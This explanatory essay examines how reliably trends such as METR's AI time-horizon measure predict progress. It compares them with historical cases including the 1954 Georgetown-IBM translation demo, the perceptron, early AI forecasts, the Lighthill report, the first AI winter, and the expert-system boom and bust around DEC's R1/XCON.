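One of the most influential trends in AI comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure behind it, the 50% time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people typically take to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts.

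To calculate an AI system's time horizon, METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks and times their successful attempts. It then has the system try each task six times. Systems do worse on tasks that take people longer, so METR fits a curve to the success rates and finds the task length at which the predicted rate falls to 50%. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, when GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, it always succeeded at around a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

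The name can mislead readers in the way McDermott described. A 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that a system can work alone for 12 hours, and AI agents usually finish a task several times faster than people do. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check the answers. The people METR times are more like new hires than staff who know the project, so an experienced employee might finish a "two-hour task" much sooner. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* says that many readers took the original study as confirmation that AGI would arrive within five years, though the study provides little evidence about AGI.

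A 50% success rate is also a low bar. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that it doesn't address reliability, which he considers the main problem with these systems. In February 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 14 hours and 30 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 1 hour and 3 minutes. METR replies that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, and very short ones, and that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. The similar rates support METR's growth trend, but an employer who needs work to be right four times out of five should still look at the 80% horizon.

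METR has also had few tasks long enough to test the best models. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less. If a model solves nearly all of the available tasks, its limit could be slightly beyond the hardest of them or far beyond. In March METR corrected an error in its statistical method, which lowered some estimates. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) gives the later figure for Opus 4.6 as 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, and warns that the recent acceleration in the chart might be a statistical artefact. The interval is also too wide to distinguish exponential growth from a logistic curve that has already reached half its ceiling. On that curve the model would be at 12 hours when the exponential predicted 24, and both figures fall within the interval.

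Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the chart is almost no evidence of whether AI will transform work, because the tasks are unrealistic and METR timed a small, biased sample of people. If METR's testers were too slow by the same factor on every task, every time horizon would be too long, but the doubling time would be unchanged. The trend would be wrong only if the error differed between short and long tasks, which is quite possible because long tasks cost more to time.

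### From twelve hours to a month

People often extend METR's line to a month of full-time work, or about 167 hours. Going from 12 hours to 167 takes 3.8 doublings. In January 2026 METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. At that rate, a model would reach a work-month about 11 months after the release of Opus 4.6 in February 2026, which is January 2027. With a doubling time of 207 days, close to the seven months METR originally reported for 2019 to 2025, it would take about 26 months, until the spring of 2028.

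The starting value matters as much as the rate. This table repeats the calculation for both ends of METR's confidence interval:

| Horizon in February 2026 | Doublings to 167 hours | Months at 89 days per doubling | Months at 207 days per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 5.1 | 15 | 34 |
| 12 hours | 3.8 | 11 | 26 |
| 66 hours | 1.3 | 4 | 9 |

The same chart therefore supports dates from mid-2026 to the end of 2028, even if growth continues at one of these two rates.

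In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated METR's earlier measurements. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and that some abilities were still improving exponentially. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, says that models including GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

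Seven months passed between the releases of Opus 4.6 and Astra. The faster rate predicts a horizon of about 63 hours for September 2026, and the slower one predicts about 24. If a work week is 40 hours, the reported value lies between the two forecasts. At 3.6 months per doubling, the horizon would reach a work-month about seven months later, around April 2027. But METR changed its tasks between the two measurements, so some of the apparent growth may come from the new test.

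### Whether the line describes real work

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extensions of METR's line with data from inside OpenAI and Google. Using a general index of benchmark scores to estimate horizons for newer models, Naam estimates that the best model of September 2026 should have had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. OpenAI's data on its own research work imply about 12 minutes, and Google's about 9. The gap is smaller when Naam compares the same models, but the estimates are still 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Because the estimates are extrapolated from METR's data, the gap is stronger evidence against extending the line than against METR's measurements.

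OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October 2026 the estimated success rate of the company's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents thus did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March. If the tasks were comparable, the length of task they could complete at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months. Researchers may have learned to give the agents more suitable work, which would account for part of the increase.

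The two kinds of data differ much more on how long a task AI can reliably complete today than on whether that length is growing quickly. Success also varies widely with the type of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

METR's November update points to a reason. Developers improve their models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and is rewarded for the successful ones. This works best where a computer can check the answer. Newsroom America reports that METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A steady trend on checkable tasks is good evidence about such tasks, but extending it to tasks that require judgement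 would take separate data. METR had earlier found similar exponential growth in several other fields, though from different starting levels.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that benchmark scores can rank systems but don't show how much better one is than another, so phrases like "improving exponentially" may describe the scale instead of the ability. Task length in hours is a more natural unit than points on an exam, but nobody knows whether going from a one-week task to a two-week task requires as much improvement as going from one hour to two.

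Trends can also bend upwards. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* discusses a METR report which found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI systems doing AI research, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redrew the report's graph with different trend lines and found that a one-time jump, followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate, also fitted quite well. The two readings give increasingly different forecasts, because a faster rate keeps adding to the lead every month and a one-time jump does not.

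### When a trend deserves trust

Despite these problems, a steady trend over many systems is usually better evidence than one striking result. A developer can tune a single model to a single test, and a single score can be lucky. It is much harder to explain away a six-year rise across dozens of models from competing companies. In 2025, METR found that an exponential curve fitted its data much better than a straight line or a hyperbolic curve, which would reach infinity at a definite date.

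A trend is also better evidence than a feeling that progress must stop soon. Someone with that feeling in 2023 would probably have had it in 2024 and 2025, and would have been wrong each time. Gordon Moore's prediction that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling held up for more than fifty years, according to The Indian Express. Moore's law is a favourable example, though, because people remember it for lasting. Judging how accurate simple trend rules are requires scored forecasts.

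A reason to expect a change in the rate of progress is more useful than a feeling that one is coming, because others can check the reason. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a forum post from early 2026, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of spending on computing. The reason given was that developers can raise that share quickly only while it is small. Tenfold growth a year means doubling every 3.6 months, the same rate Faisal reports for November, so there was no sign yet of the slowdown, though the period the prediction covers runs to the end of 2027.

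Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, recommend watching several imperfect measures together instead of looking for a perfect one. Leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, but spending on computing and the regular gains from larger models give some indication of the near future. They also suggest deciding in advance what evidence would change one's mind. For example, if AI systems could independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, people who expect AGI to take a long time should revise their assumptions. To count, the projects would have to include the parts that a computer cannot check. By METR's measure, AI systems could complete projects of that length in 2027.

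## Case reports: the first boom and its end, 1954 to 1974

Much of the early optimism about AI rested on single demonstrations, because researchers in the 1950s had no long record of scores to extrapolate from. The first demonstration to reach newspaper front pages was of a translation program.

### Sixty sentences of Russian

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian punched Russian sentences onto cards, and a computer printed them in English. One translation read "We transmit thoughts by means of speech." Georgetown University had supplied the linguistics and IBM the programming. According to Hutchins's *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, the system had six rules and 250 dictionary entries, counting word stems and endings separately.

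Each entry had one or two English equivalents and some code numbers. The computer followed rules to check the codes of neighbouring entries, choose between the two equivalents, and keep or reverse the word order. For example, the Russian stem "ugl-" can mean angle or coal. The computer printed "angle" if the ending was "-a" and "coal" if it was "-ya". The program did not analyse the grammar of a sentence and could not distinguish nouns from verbs.

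The linguists chose the sentences in advance. IBM counted more than sixty in its press release, mostly short statements about organic chemistry, such as "TNT is prepared out of coal". About a dozen were on general subjects, and newspapers preferred to quote those. The Russian sentences included no questions, negatives or compound sentences, and nearly all the verbs were in the third person. Hutchins (2004) considers whether the demonstration was a fraud. The program did produce the translations, and with more dictionary entries it could have handled other chemistry sentences built on the same patterns. But the team had written entries and codes for the general sentences specifically for the demonstration.

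Leon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, said in the press release that electronic translation in important areas of several languages "may well be an accomplished fact" in "five, perhaps three, years". He added that nobody could yet put in a Russian book and get out an English one, and he called the experiment a "Kitty Hawk", after the site of the Wright brothers' first flights. Plumb (1954) wrote in *Russian is turned into English by a fast electronic translator*, a front-page New York Times article, that there were "no foreseeable limits" to the number of words the device could store. A New York Herald Tribune reporter predicted that the machine would eventually work out what "taxied" and "apron" meant in a sentence about a pilot. Hutchins thinks this prediction was probably the reporter's own.

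The newspapers did report the 250 words and the six rules, so a careful reader had good reason to doubt the date. Dostert guessed that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words, which is 80 times the vocabulary with only 17 times as many rules. The demonstration did not test this guess, and a larger dictionary brings in more words with several meanings and more kinds of sentence. Dostert had been a sceptic until 1952, when he attended a conference on machine translation organised by Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who coined the phrase "first-step fallacy".

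Other translation researchers disliked the publicity and thought the system was obviously incomplete. Georgetown received no official support for further work until June 1956, when it got a grant from the CIA through the National Science Foundation, apparently prompted by Soviet interest in the subject. According to Hutchins, the new, much larger team studied the 1954 codes for a few months and then abandoned that approach.

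### The ALPAC report

In 1964 the US agencies funding machine translation set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to review it. ALPAC (1966) defined machine translation as producing useful text without human editing. It concluded that there had been no machine translation of general scientific writing, "and none is in immediate prospect". When the Georgetown project tried to produce useful translations in 1962, people had to edit the output, and the whole process took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary translation. A version of the Georgetown system translated the Russian for guinea pigs as "the maritime piglets". In one experiment, readers of unedited physics translations were 21% slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower.

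ALPAC printed passages like this alongside more readable sentences from the 1954 demonstration and called the early results "deceptively encouraging". Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, considers the comparison a major flaw because the later systems had to translate unprepared text, while the 1954 program handled only sentences its makers had built it to translate. He is right that the comparison was unfair to the later systems, but it does show how much the choice of sentences contributed to the success of the 1954 demonstration.

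ALPAC also objected on economic grounds. One government service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 a month, so even a fairly good program would have competed with plentiful human labour. ALPAC recommended continuing basic research "in the name of science", but saw no practical need for machine translation. It considered only the American government's need to read Russian, not what businesses or other countries might want.

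Hutchins blames the 1966 ALPAC report for ending substantial American funding of machine translation for about twenty years, although Georgetown had received no funding after 1963 and the University of Texas continued its project until 1975. He also thinks the agencies had spent $12–13 million on translation research, rather than the $20 million that ALPAC reported for translation and related subjects.

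### The perceptron and two opposite errors

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt of Cornell University wanted to build a machine that learned as a brain might, using a network of simplified nerve cells. He called it the perceptron. Its first public demonstration was in Washington on 7 July 1958. The demonstration used a simulation on a five-ton IBM 704 computer instead of the machine itself, according to Guinness World Records' *First artificial neural network*. After about fifty attempts, the simulation learned to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right.

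The next day the New York Times reported that the Navy, which was funding the work, expected the machine to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning* quotes a Times headline from 13 July, "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself". The headline was partly true, because nobody had written a rule for telling left from right, but learning to sort two kinds of card was no evidence that a machine would become conscious.

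A simple perceptron multiplies each input by an adjustable weight, adds the results and answers yes if the total is above a threshold. When it makes a mistake, it changes the weights. However long it trains, there are some simple tasks that it cannot learn. Suppose it has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer yes when exactly one of them is 1. If the weights are w₁ and w₂ and the threshold is t, it needs:

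- w₁ > t and w₂ > t, to answer yes when only one input is 1
- t ≥ 0, to answer no when both inputs are 0
- w₁ + w₂ ≤ t, to answer no when both inputs are 1

The first condition makes w₁ + w₂ greater than 2t, and since t is not negative, 2t is at least t. This contradicts the last condition, so no choice of weights works. Adding another layer of cells solves the problem, but in the 1960s nobody knew how to train such a network.

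In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published *Perceptrons*, a book of proofs about the limits of simple neural networks. Russell and Norvig write in their standard AI textbook that funding for neural networks then "soon dwindled to almost nothing". Muehlhauser (2016) quotes this passage in a study of past AI forecasts written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy Project.

Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, disputes the usual account that researchers had to abandon neural networks because further progress was impossible. Olazaran argues that this became the official history because a rival approach, symbolic AI, was establishing itself and its supporters needed to justify their claim to money and authority. Symbolic AI programs manipulate symbols according to explicit rules, and Minsky was one of the approach's leading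 supporters. Researchers rewrote the history when neural networks revived in the late 1980s. Papert (1988) likens the standard version to a fairy tale but admits that he is not a neutral observer.

The proofs were correct, but taking them to rule out all neural networks was extrapolating too far. Today's language models are neural networks with many layers, and they translate well. Rosenblatt's supporters had too little evidence for their claims in 1958, and some later critics made the same mistake when they dismissed the whole approach.

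### What Simon, Minsky and Good predicted

Herbert Simon, Minsky and I. J. Good made most of the famous early forecasts. Simon was an economist who helped write some of the first AI programs, and Good was a British mathematician. Muehlhauser traced many of their predictions to the original sources. The table lists the main predictions.

| Year | Forecaster | Prediction | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Simon | Machines will handle a range of problems "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied" | "in a visible future" |
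| 1959 | Good | "a really useful artificial brain" | "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2" |
| 1960 | Simon | Machines will be capable of "doing any work that a man can do" | "within twenty years" |
| 1961 | Minsky | "machines may surpass us in general intelligence" | "Within our lifetime" |
| 1965 | Good | A machine that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" | "more probable than not" in the twentieth century |
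| 1967 | Minsky | The problem of creating AI "will be substantially solved" | "Within a generation" |
| 1970 | Good | An ultraintelligent machine, as he had defined it in 1965 | "c. 1994 ± 10" |

In the same 1957 talk, Simon predicted that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match forty years later. The early optimism came partly from a belief that chess contained the essence of human thought, so a program that mastered it could be extended to everything else.

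Simon's sentence about "any work that a man can do" comes from a discussion of jobs. He went on to say people would keep their greatest comparative advantage in work such as operating earth-moving equipment, solving some unstructured problems and dealing with other people face to face. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon was predicting human-level AI.

The context weakens Simon's prediction about jobs more than his prediction about machines. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary should still leave the typing to him, because her time is worth more in the operating theatre. In the same way, Simon could have expected machines to be able to do everything while people kept some of the work. In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh quotes another of Simon's statements from 1960, which predicted the technical capability of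 "substituting machines for any and all human functions in organizations" in "much less than 25 years".

In 1959 Good forecast that the machine would take 13 to 30 years, which meant roughly 1972 to 1989. The forecast was conditional on someone building it within a century, which he thought likely but not certain. By 1970 he had moved his central date from 1979 to 1994, so the expected wait had grown from 20 years to 24. He did at least revise his forecast, and he gave a range that others could check.

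The most extreme quotation may be false. In a 1970 Life magazine article about Shakey, a robot in California, Brad Darrach quoted Minsky as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in "from three to eight years". Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal. Darrach also described the robot hurrying from office to office, but Bert Raphael, who worked on Shakey, said the team had never demonstrated anything for Darrach. The article misspelled Shakey's name and gave Alan Turing's first name as "Ronald".

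Minsky later said he had agreed with John McCarthy, another founder of AI, that an intelligent system might take four to four hundred years. The earliest record Muehlhauser found of Minsky endorsing this range is from 1981, so it isn't good evidence of what he thought in 1970. Minsky's 1967 prediction, which he published himself, is enough to show his optimism without the magazine's version.

### What other computer scientists expected

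Most early AI papers made no forecast, and some well-known researchers were cautious. In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would not do much thinking of military significance on their own until 1980. He expected people and computers to work closely together for perhaps fifteen years before then, but added that the fifteen years "may be 10 or 500".

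In 1972, the computer scientist Donald Michie surveyed 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. He asked when computers would show intelligence at an adult human level. Of the respondents, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years, and 42% said in more than 50. (The figures add up to 101% because of rounding.)

The most common answer was more than 50 years, though nearly six in ten respondents expected success by 2022. The 27% who expected it by 1992 were wrong. Few people thought computers had reached an adult human level by 2022, but whether everyone who said 20 to 50 years was also wrong depends on how that level is defined. Respondents were not asked how confident they were, so someone 51% sure of a date before 1992 would have given the same answer as someone certain of it.

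### Dreyfus's objection

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote the most substantial early critique, a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation called *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*. He observed that work on games, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition had begun with quick successes and then slowed. He compared this work to alchemy, which had produced real results with chemicals but used methods that could never have made gold.

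Dreyfus thought progress had slowed because people do things that the programs of the time could not. A good chess player notices that one part of the board looks weak and then works out a few moves there, whereas a program had to search through moves across the whole board. People also use context to interpret ambiguous words, and can tell which features of a situation matter without first listing all of them. Dreyfus doubted that programmers could turn these abilities into explicit rules.

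Muehlhauser expected to side with Dreyfus's critics, but after reading the report he judged its criticism of 1960s AI "largely correct, for roughly the right reasons". He admits he can't know whether he would have found it convincing in 1965, without hindsight. Historians of AI disagree about Dreyfus, and some say he argued badly and was poorly informed.

Dreyfus often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a computer programmed with the symbolic methods of his day. The narrower claim about symbolic methods has held up much better. Neural networks running on digital computers now use context to translate ambiguous sentences without a rule for each case. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had been more careful in 1961. He suggested that efficient pattern recognition and translation might require "a different type of computer than any we have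 today", in which groups of components worked together and no single part had an easily described job.

AI researchers mostly ignored Dreyfus, and those who answered often misrepresented him. In 1967 the MIT chess program Mac Hack beat him, and his opponents enjoyed this because he had written dismissively about how badly computers played. But Dreyfus was an amateur, and his loss was weak evidence about whether programs with explicit rules could understand language.

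### The Lighthill report

In 1972 Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an eminent applied mathematician, to review AI. According to Haigh, the council wanted to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the country's leading AI centre, where the staff had been quarrelling.

Lighthill's report, published in 1973, divided the field into three parts. He approved of practical automation, such as machines that read printed characters, and of computer models of the brain. He opposed the work meant to connect the two, which included building general-purpose robots, and he expected researchers to give it up within 25 years. He wrote that no part of AI had made discoveries that "produced the major impact that was then promised".

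His main technical objection was the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities as a problem gets larger. If a game offers 30 moves at each turn, a program that looks two moves ahead must consider 900 sequences. If it looks ten moves ahead, it must consider about 590 trillion, which would take almost 19 years at a million sequences a second. A program can therefore do well on a small version of a problem and fail on a slightly larger one. Programmers could get round this by supplying detailed knowledge of a problem, but then the program would be useful only for that problem.

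The council published the report with several responses, including one from Michie. In May 1973 Lighthill debated Michie, McCarthy and the psychologist Richard Gregory at the Royal Institution in London, and the BBC broadcast the debate. McCarthy later objected that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning. That was a fair answer to the suggestion that they had overlooked it, but it did not show that they had a solution. Lighthill, for his part, was too pessimistic, since researchers were still working on general-purpose AI and robots 25 years later.

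Haigh cites another historian, Jon Agar, who argued that AI researchers had made the field vulnerable by blurring the line between particular techniques and general intelligence. This let them turn narrow achievements into vast promises, but it also let Lighthill attack the whole field by denying that the techniques were connected to general intelligence. Afterwards, according to Russell and Norvig, the British government ended support for AI research at all but two universities.

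### Causes of the first winter

American funding changed for reasons largely unrelated to Lighthill. The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) was the main funder in the 1960s. According to Haigh, its AI budget was reportedly larger than all other funders' combined, and MIT and Stanford received most of the money. ARPA chose laboratories without formal competition and did not require specific results.

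During the Vietnam War, Congress became concerned about the military's influence over universities. The Mansfield Amendment of 1969 limited the Defense Department to research with a military purpose. According to Haigh's article in Communications of the ACM, an explicit restriction on ARPA came in 1973. A laboratory could lose its grant because its work had no clear military use, even if it had kept every promise it made.

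Disappointment did matter, however. The roboticist Hans Moravec recalled that researchers had promised ARPA too much and then felt unable to promise less in the next proposal, so they promised more. Some of the agency's staff lost patience. In the 1970s, computer scientists also found mathematical evidence that the work was hard, showing that many central problems in planning, reasoning and game playing were NP-complete or harder. Every known method that solves all cases of such a problem can take explosively longer as the problem grows. Researchers could still find methods that worked in some cases, but they had less reason to expect a single breakthrough to solve everything.

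Because these causes overlapped, nobody can say how much money AI would have lost if its founders had been more modest. Historians also disagree about whether there was an AI winter in the 1970s. Some say one began in about 1973 or 1974, but Russell and Norvig describe "a dose of reality" from 1966 to 1973, and Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher who wrote a history of the field, calls roughly 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes".

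Haigh argues that the first AI winter never happened. By his count, the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main American society for computer scientists, grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978, an average of about 23% a year in what were supposedly the worst years. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also became more common in books. Haigh suggests that the cuts hurt a few famous laboratories, whose staff and graduates went on to give the keynote speeches and write the memoirs.

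But membership measures interest, not funding. If funding stays level while the number of researchers nearly triples, each has about a third as much. Expectations clearly did fall. Muehlhauser found that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, and a later collection of forecasts contains only three individual predictions of it from 1971 to 1992. So the field could have grown in the 1970s while its members became less ambitious.

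These episodes cannot show how often AI researchers were too optimistic, because nobody kept a list of everything researchers predicted in the 1950s and 1960s. Six failed forecasts would be 60% of ten forecasts but only 6% of a hundred. The episodes also don't show that AI researchers were unusual in making bold promises. Haigh points out that people made overly optimistic predictions about computer graphics, databases and communication by computer in the same years, and that engineers eventually met and surpassed those predictions.

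The forecasts people remember are also not independent of each other. Simon and Minsky belonged to the same small circle, and when Minsky made his prediction in 1961, he added that he believed Simon and his colleagues agreed with him.

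## Case reports: expert systems and the second winter, 1980 to 1993

By the late 1970s most AI researchers had stopped predicting human-level machines. The next boom grew out of an expert system that checked orders for computers. Expert systems solve narrow problems by applying rules that programmers have collected from human specialists, each specifying what to do under particular conditions. Programmers keep the rules separate from the inference engine, the part of the program that selects the next rule to apply, so in principle they can add knowledge without rewriting anything else.

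### R1 at Digital Equipment

The Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) let its customers choose a computer's parts from a catalogue of hundreds. Some orders lacked essential parts or included parts that didn't work together, so technical editors had to check them. DEC had tried several times to automate the job and failed. In December 1978 John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University offered to build an expert system for it, which he named R1. (Drew McDermott, who complained about programmers naming a loop "UNDERSTAND", was a different person, at Yale.)

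In *The Formative Years*, John McDermott translates one of R1's rules into English. If the program had picked a module for connecting terminals and found enough free slots of the right type, the rule made it check whether there was also panel space for the module. The first version of R1 had about 250 rules and took three months of work. It could handle simple orders, and McDermott guessed that it had half the knowledge it needed. By September 1979 it had about 750 rules, so the special cases had taken twice as many rules as the basic job.

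DEC tested R1 much more fairly than IBM and Georgetown had tested their translation program in 1954. DEC used its 50 most recent orders instead of letting the programmer choose examples, and six experts spent about an hour checking most orders for mistakes. They found 12, so at least 38 orders (76%) had none. All but two of the mistakes concerned finer details than human configurers normally worked out. DEC and McDermott corrected the program after each batch of ten orders, so the result doesn't describe any single version. DEC began using R1 regularly in January 1980 and called it XCON.

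Russell and Norvig's textbook, which Muehlhauser quotes, says that by 1986 R1 was saving DEC an estimated $40 million a year. Other published estimates are $25 million a year and $40 million over six years. Even the lowest figure is impressive for a program that took less than one person-year to prepare for regular use.

Expecting similar results elsewhere was risky, however. McDermott thought the task had been "a perfect size". He and DEC had almost started with an older line of computers, which had more than ten times as many components and vaguer rules for combining them. If they had, he believed, DEC would probably never have adopted R1. Fitting parts into a cabinet also suited the method, because a program with enough knowledge could do it in order without undoing a step.

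By 1988 the chemical company DuPont was using 100 expert systems, which together saved an estimated $10 million a year, or about $100,000 each. By the highest estimate, R1 saved 400 times as much as the average DuPont system. DuPont's systems may still have been worth building if they were cheap, but a manager who took R1 as typical would have expected far too much from them.

### Japan's announcement and the replies to it

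In 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers, and set aside $850 million for it. The ministry wanted machines that could hold conversations, translate languages, interpret pictures and reason like people.

American companies responded by forming a research consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation. In 1983 the Pentagon's research agency, by then called DARPA, began the Strategic Computing Initiative, which had spent $100 million on 92 projects by 1985. Britain started the £350 million Alvey programme, also in 1983, and restored much of the AI funding it had cut after the Lighthill report.

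These governments and companies committed their money before the Japanese project had produced results that could justify it. This was a clear case of the pattern van Lente described, in which a promise turns into a requirement.

There were other reasons to spend besides the announcement, though. R1 was already in use, and the American consortium and the Japanese project both included work on chips and on how people interact with computers. A government could sensibly fund chip research because of Japanese competition without believing that anyone was about to build a reasoning machine.

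Stephen Polit, in *R1 And Beyond*, describes the same period from inside DEC. After XCON's commercial success, the press began to cover AI widely around 1982, and other corporations became interested in expert systems. DEC, which had not committed heavily to AI when it supported R1, suddenly became known as one of its leading practitioners.

### The 1984 warning

The American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) held a panel on excessive expectations at its 1984 conference. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) is the transcript. Drew McDermott, the panel's chair, described a worst-case scenario for five years later, which some researchers were already calling the "AI winter". The table compares his scenario with what happened.

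| Drew McDermott's worst case | What happened |
|---|---|
| Strategic Computing collapses because its autonomous vehicles don't work | DARPA cut the programme's AI funding deeply from 1987, and the vehicle never entered service |
| The Fifth Generation project goes nowhere and Japan's government gives up on computing | The project ended in 1992 without meeting its main goals, but the government went on funding computer research |
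| Every start-up fails | Most makers of Lisp machines had failed by the early 1990s, but several expert-system firms lasted until the late 1990s or longer |
| Texas Instruments and other large companies lose interest | Texas Instruments and Xerox left the field |
| Researchers rename their projects to avoid the term "AI" | Many did |

McDermott described the future fairly well but thought neither this scenario nor a milder version was very likely. That wasn't necessarily bad judgement, since government funding was rising and his worst case needed several things to go wrong together.

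Roger Schank, an AI researcher at Yale, was more worried. He thought the danger came from big business and that the press was irrelevant. Large companies were setting up AI groups, many of whose members had read a book on AI but had no training in it. He expected that when these groups disappointed them, company presidents would complain to senior people at the Defense Department, and researchers would lose their funding. Schank also told of a property developer who wanted to build an industrial park for expert-system companies. The developer believed that an expert system contained everything a person knew, and he held to that definition when Schank told him that nobody knew how to build such a thing.

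Other panellists thought the danger was small. John McDermott argued that people who got a program that was useful, but less useful than they had hoped, would revise their expectations and keep paying. Ron Ohlander of DARPA expected government funding to continue. When an audience member reminded him that the agency had dropped its speech-understanding research in the 1970s, Ohlander put the chances of something similar happening again at "nil".

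Someone else in the audience asked for examples of successful expert systems other than R1. John McDermott named several, but he didn't know how widely their owners used them or how much money the systems saved. McDermott was one of the best-informed people in the field, yet four years after R1 went into service he could vouch only for R1 and a few newer systems at DEC.

Drew McDermott wanted researchers to prevent a winter by "disciplining ourselves and educating the public". But a researcher who promised less than everyone else would probably have lost money and staff to the others. Schank himself said he "got scared and started a company at the same time". The cost of maintaining expert systems and the arrival of faster computers also contributed to the winter, and more modest claims wouldn't have prevented either.

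### How the boom ended

Most AI programmers used the language Lisp, and companies such as Symbolics sold expensive workstations designed to run it. By 1987 general-purpose workstations from firms such as Sun could run Lisp programs well at a much lower price. The market for Lisp machines, worth about half a billion dollars, collapsed within a year. Customers could run the same expert systems on a Sun, so the collapse didn't necessarily mean they had lost confidence in AI.

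Maintenance was a more fundamental problem. Polit had warned that it was probably the largest cost of an expert system. DEC's engineers needed about a year, and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon, to take over XCON. The company later trained maintenance staff with a fourteen-week course and a nine-month apprenticeship.

*Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway et al., 1987) reports that XCON had 6,200 rules and that about half of them changed every year. The program still worked satisfactorily, but it was getting harder to change, so DEC designed a new programming language and began writing a successor. XCON's successful first year could not have revealed this problem, which grew as XCON gained rules and DEC sold more products.

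In *Implications for AI Research*, the AI researcher Ted Senator (2026) estimates that companies were investing about $1 billion a year in expert systems by 1985. He writes that people came to see the technology as a failure because the programs were brittle, lacked common sense, couldn't learn and handled uncertain information badly. Brittle programs gave unreliable answers at or beyond the edge of their knowledge.

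Some systems also solved problems that mattered less than their builders thought. A program that diagnosed diseases well saved doctors little time, because diagnosis is a small part of their work. Several companies sold "shells", or expert systems without rules, and found that customers wanted the rules, which were the most expensive part to produce.

Jack Schwartz took over the DARPA office responsible for AI in 1987, dismissed expert systems as "clever programming" and cut AI funding deeply. Schank had expected company presidents to turn the government against AI, but here a new official's opinion of the research seems to have been enough. People inside the programme also blamed poor communication and organisation. Strategic Computing's autonomous vehicle and its assistant for pilots survived the cuts, but neither entered service. The armed forces did use DART, a military planning program,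 in the Gulf War, and DARPA later said it had repaid the agency's entire thirty-year investment in AI.

The Fifth Generation project ended in June 1992. It had produced experimental parallel computers, which split a problem between many processors, and software for programming them. These machines could not hold a conversation or reason like people. The project had met some engineering goals, but the 1981 announcement had attracted attention by promising much more.

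### Why the two winters are not one pattern

Muehlhauser thinks the hype of the early 1980s was mainly about narrow, commercially useful programs and not about human-level AI, though he calls the evidence mixed. A 1982 article in Fortune opened with the question of whether researchers were close to a breakthrough as important as the Industrial Revolution, but the rest described how hard it was to get even simple programs to work. It quoted Patrick Winston of MIT, who worried that a fad would create "romantic expectations" and then great disappointment. In 1984 the same journalist reported that Minsky and Schank considered expert systems largely twenty-year-old programming techniques that cheaper computers had made practical.

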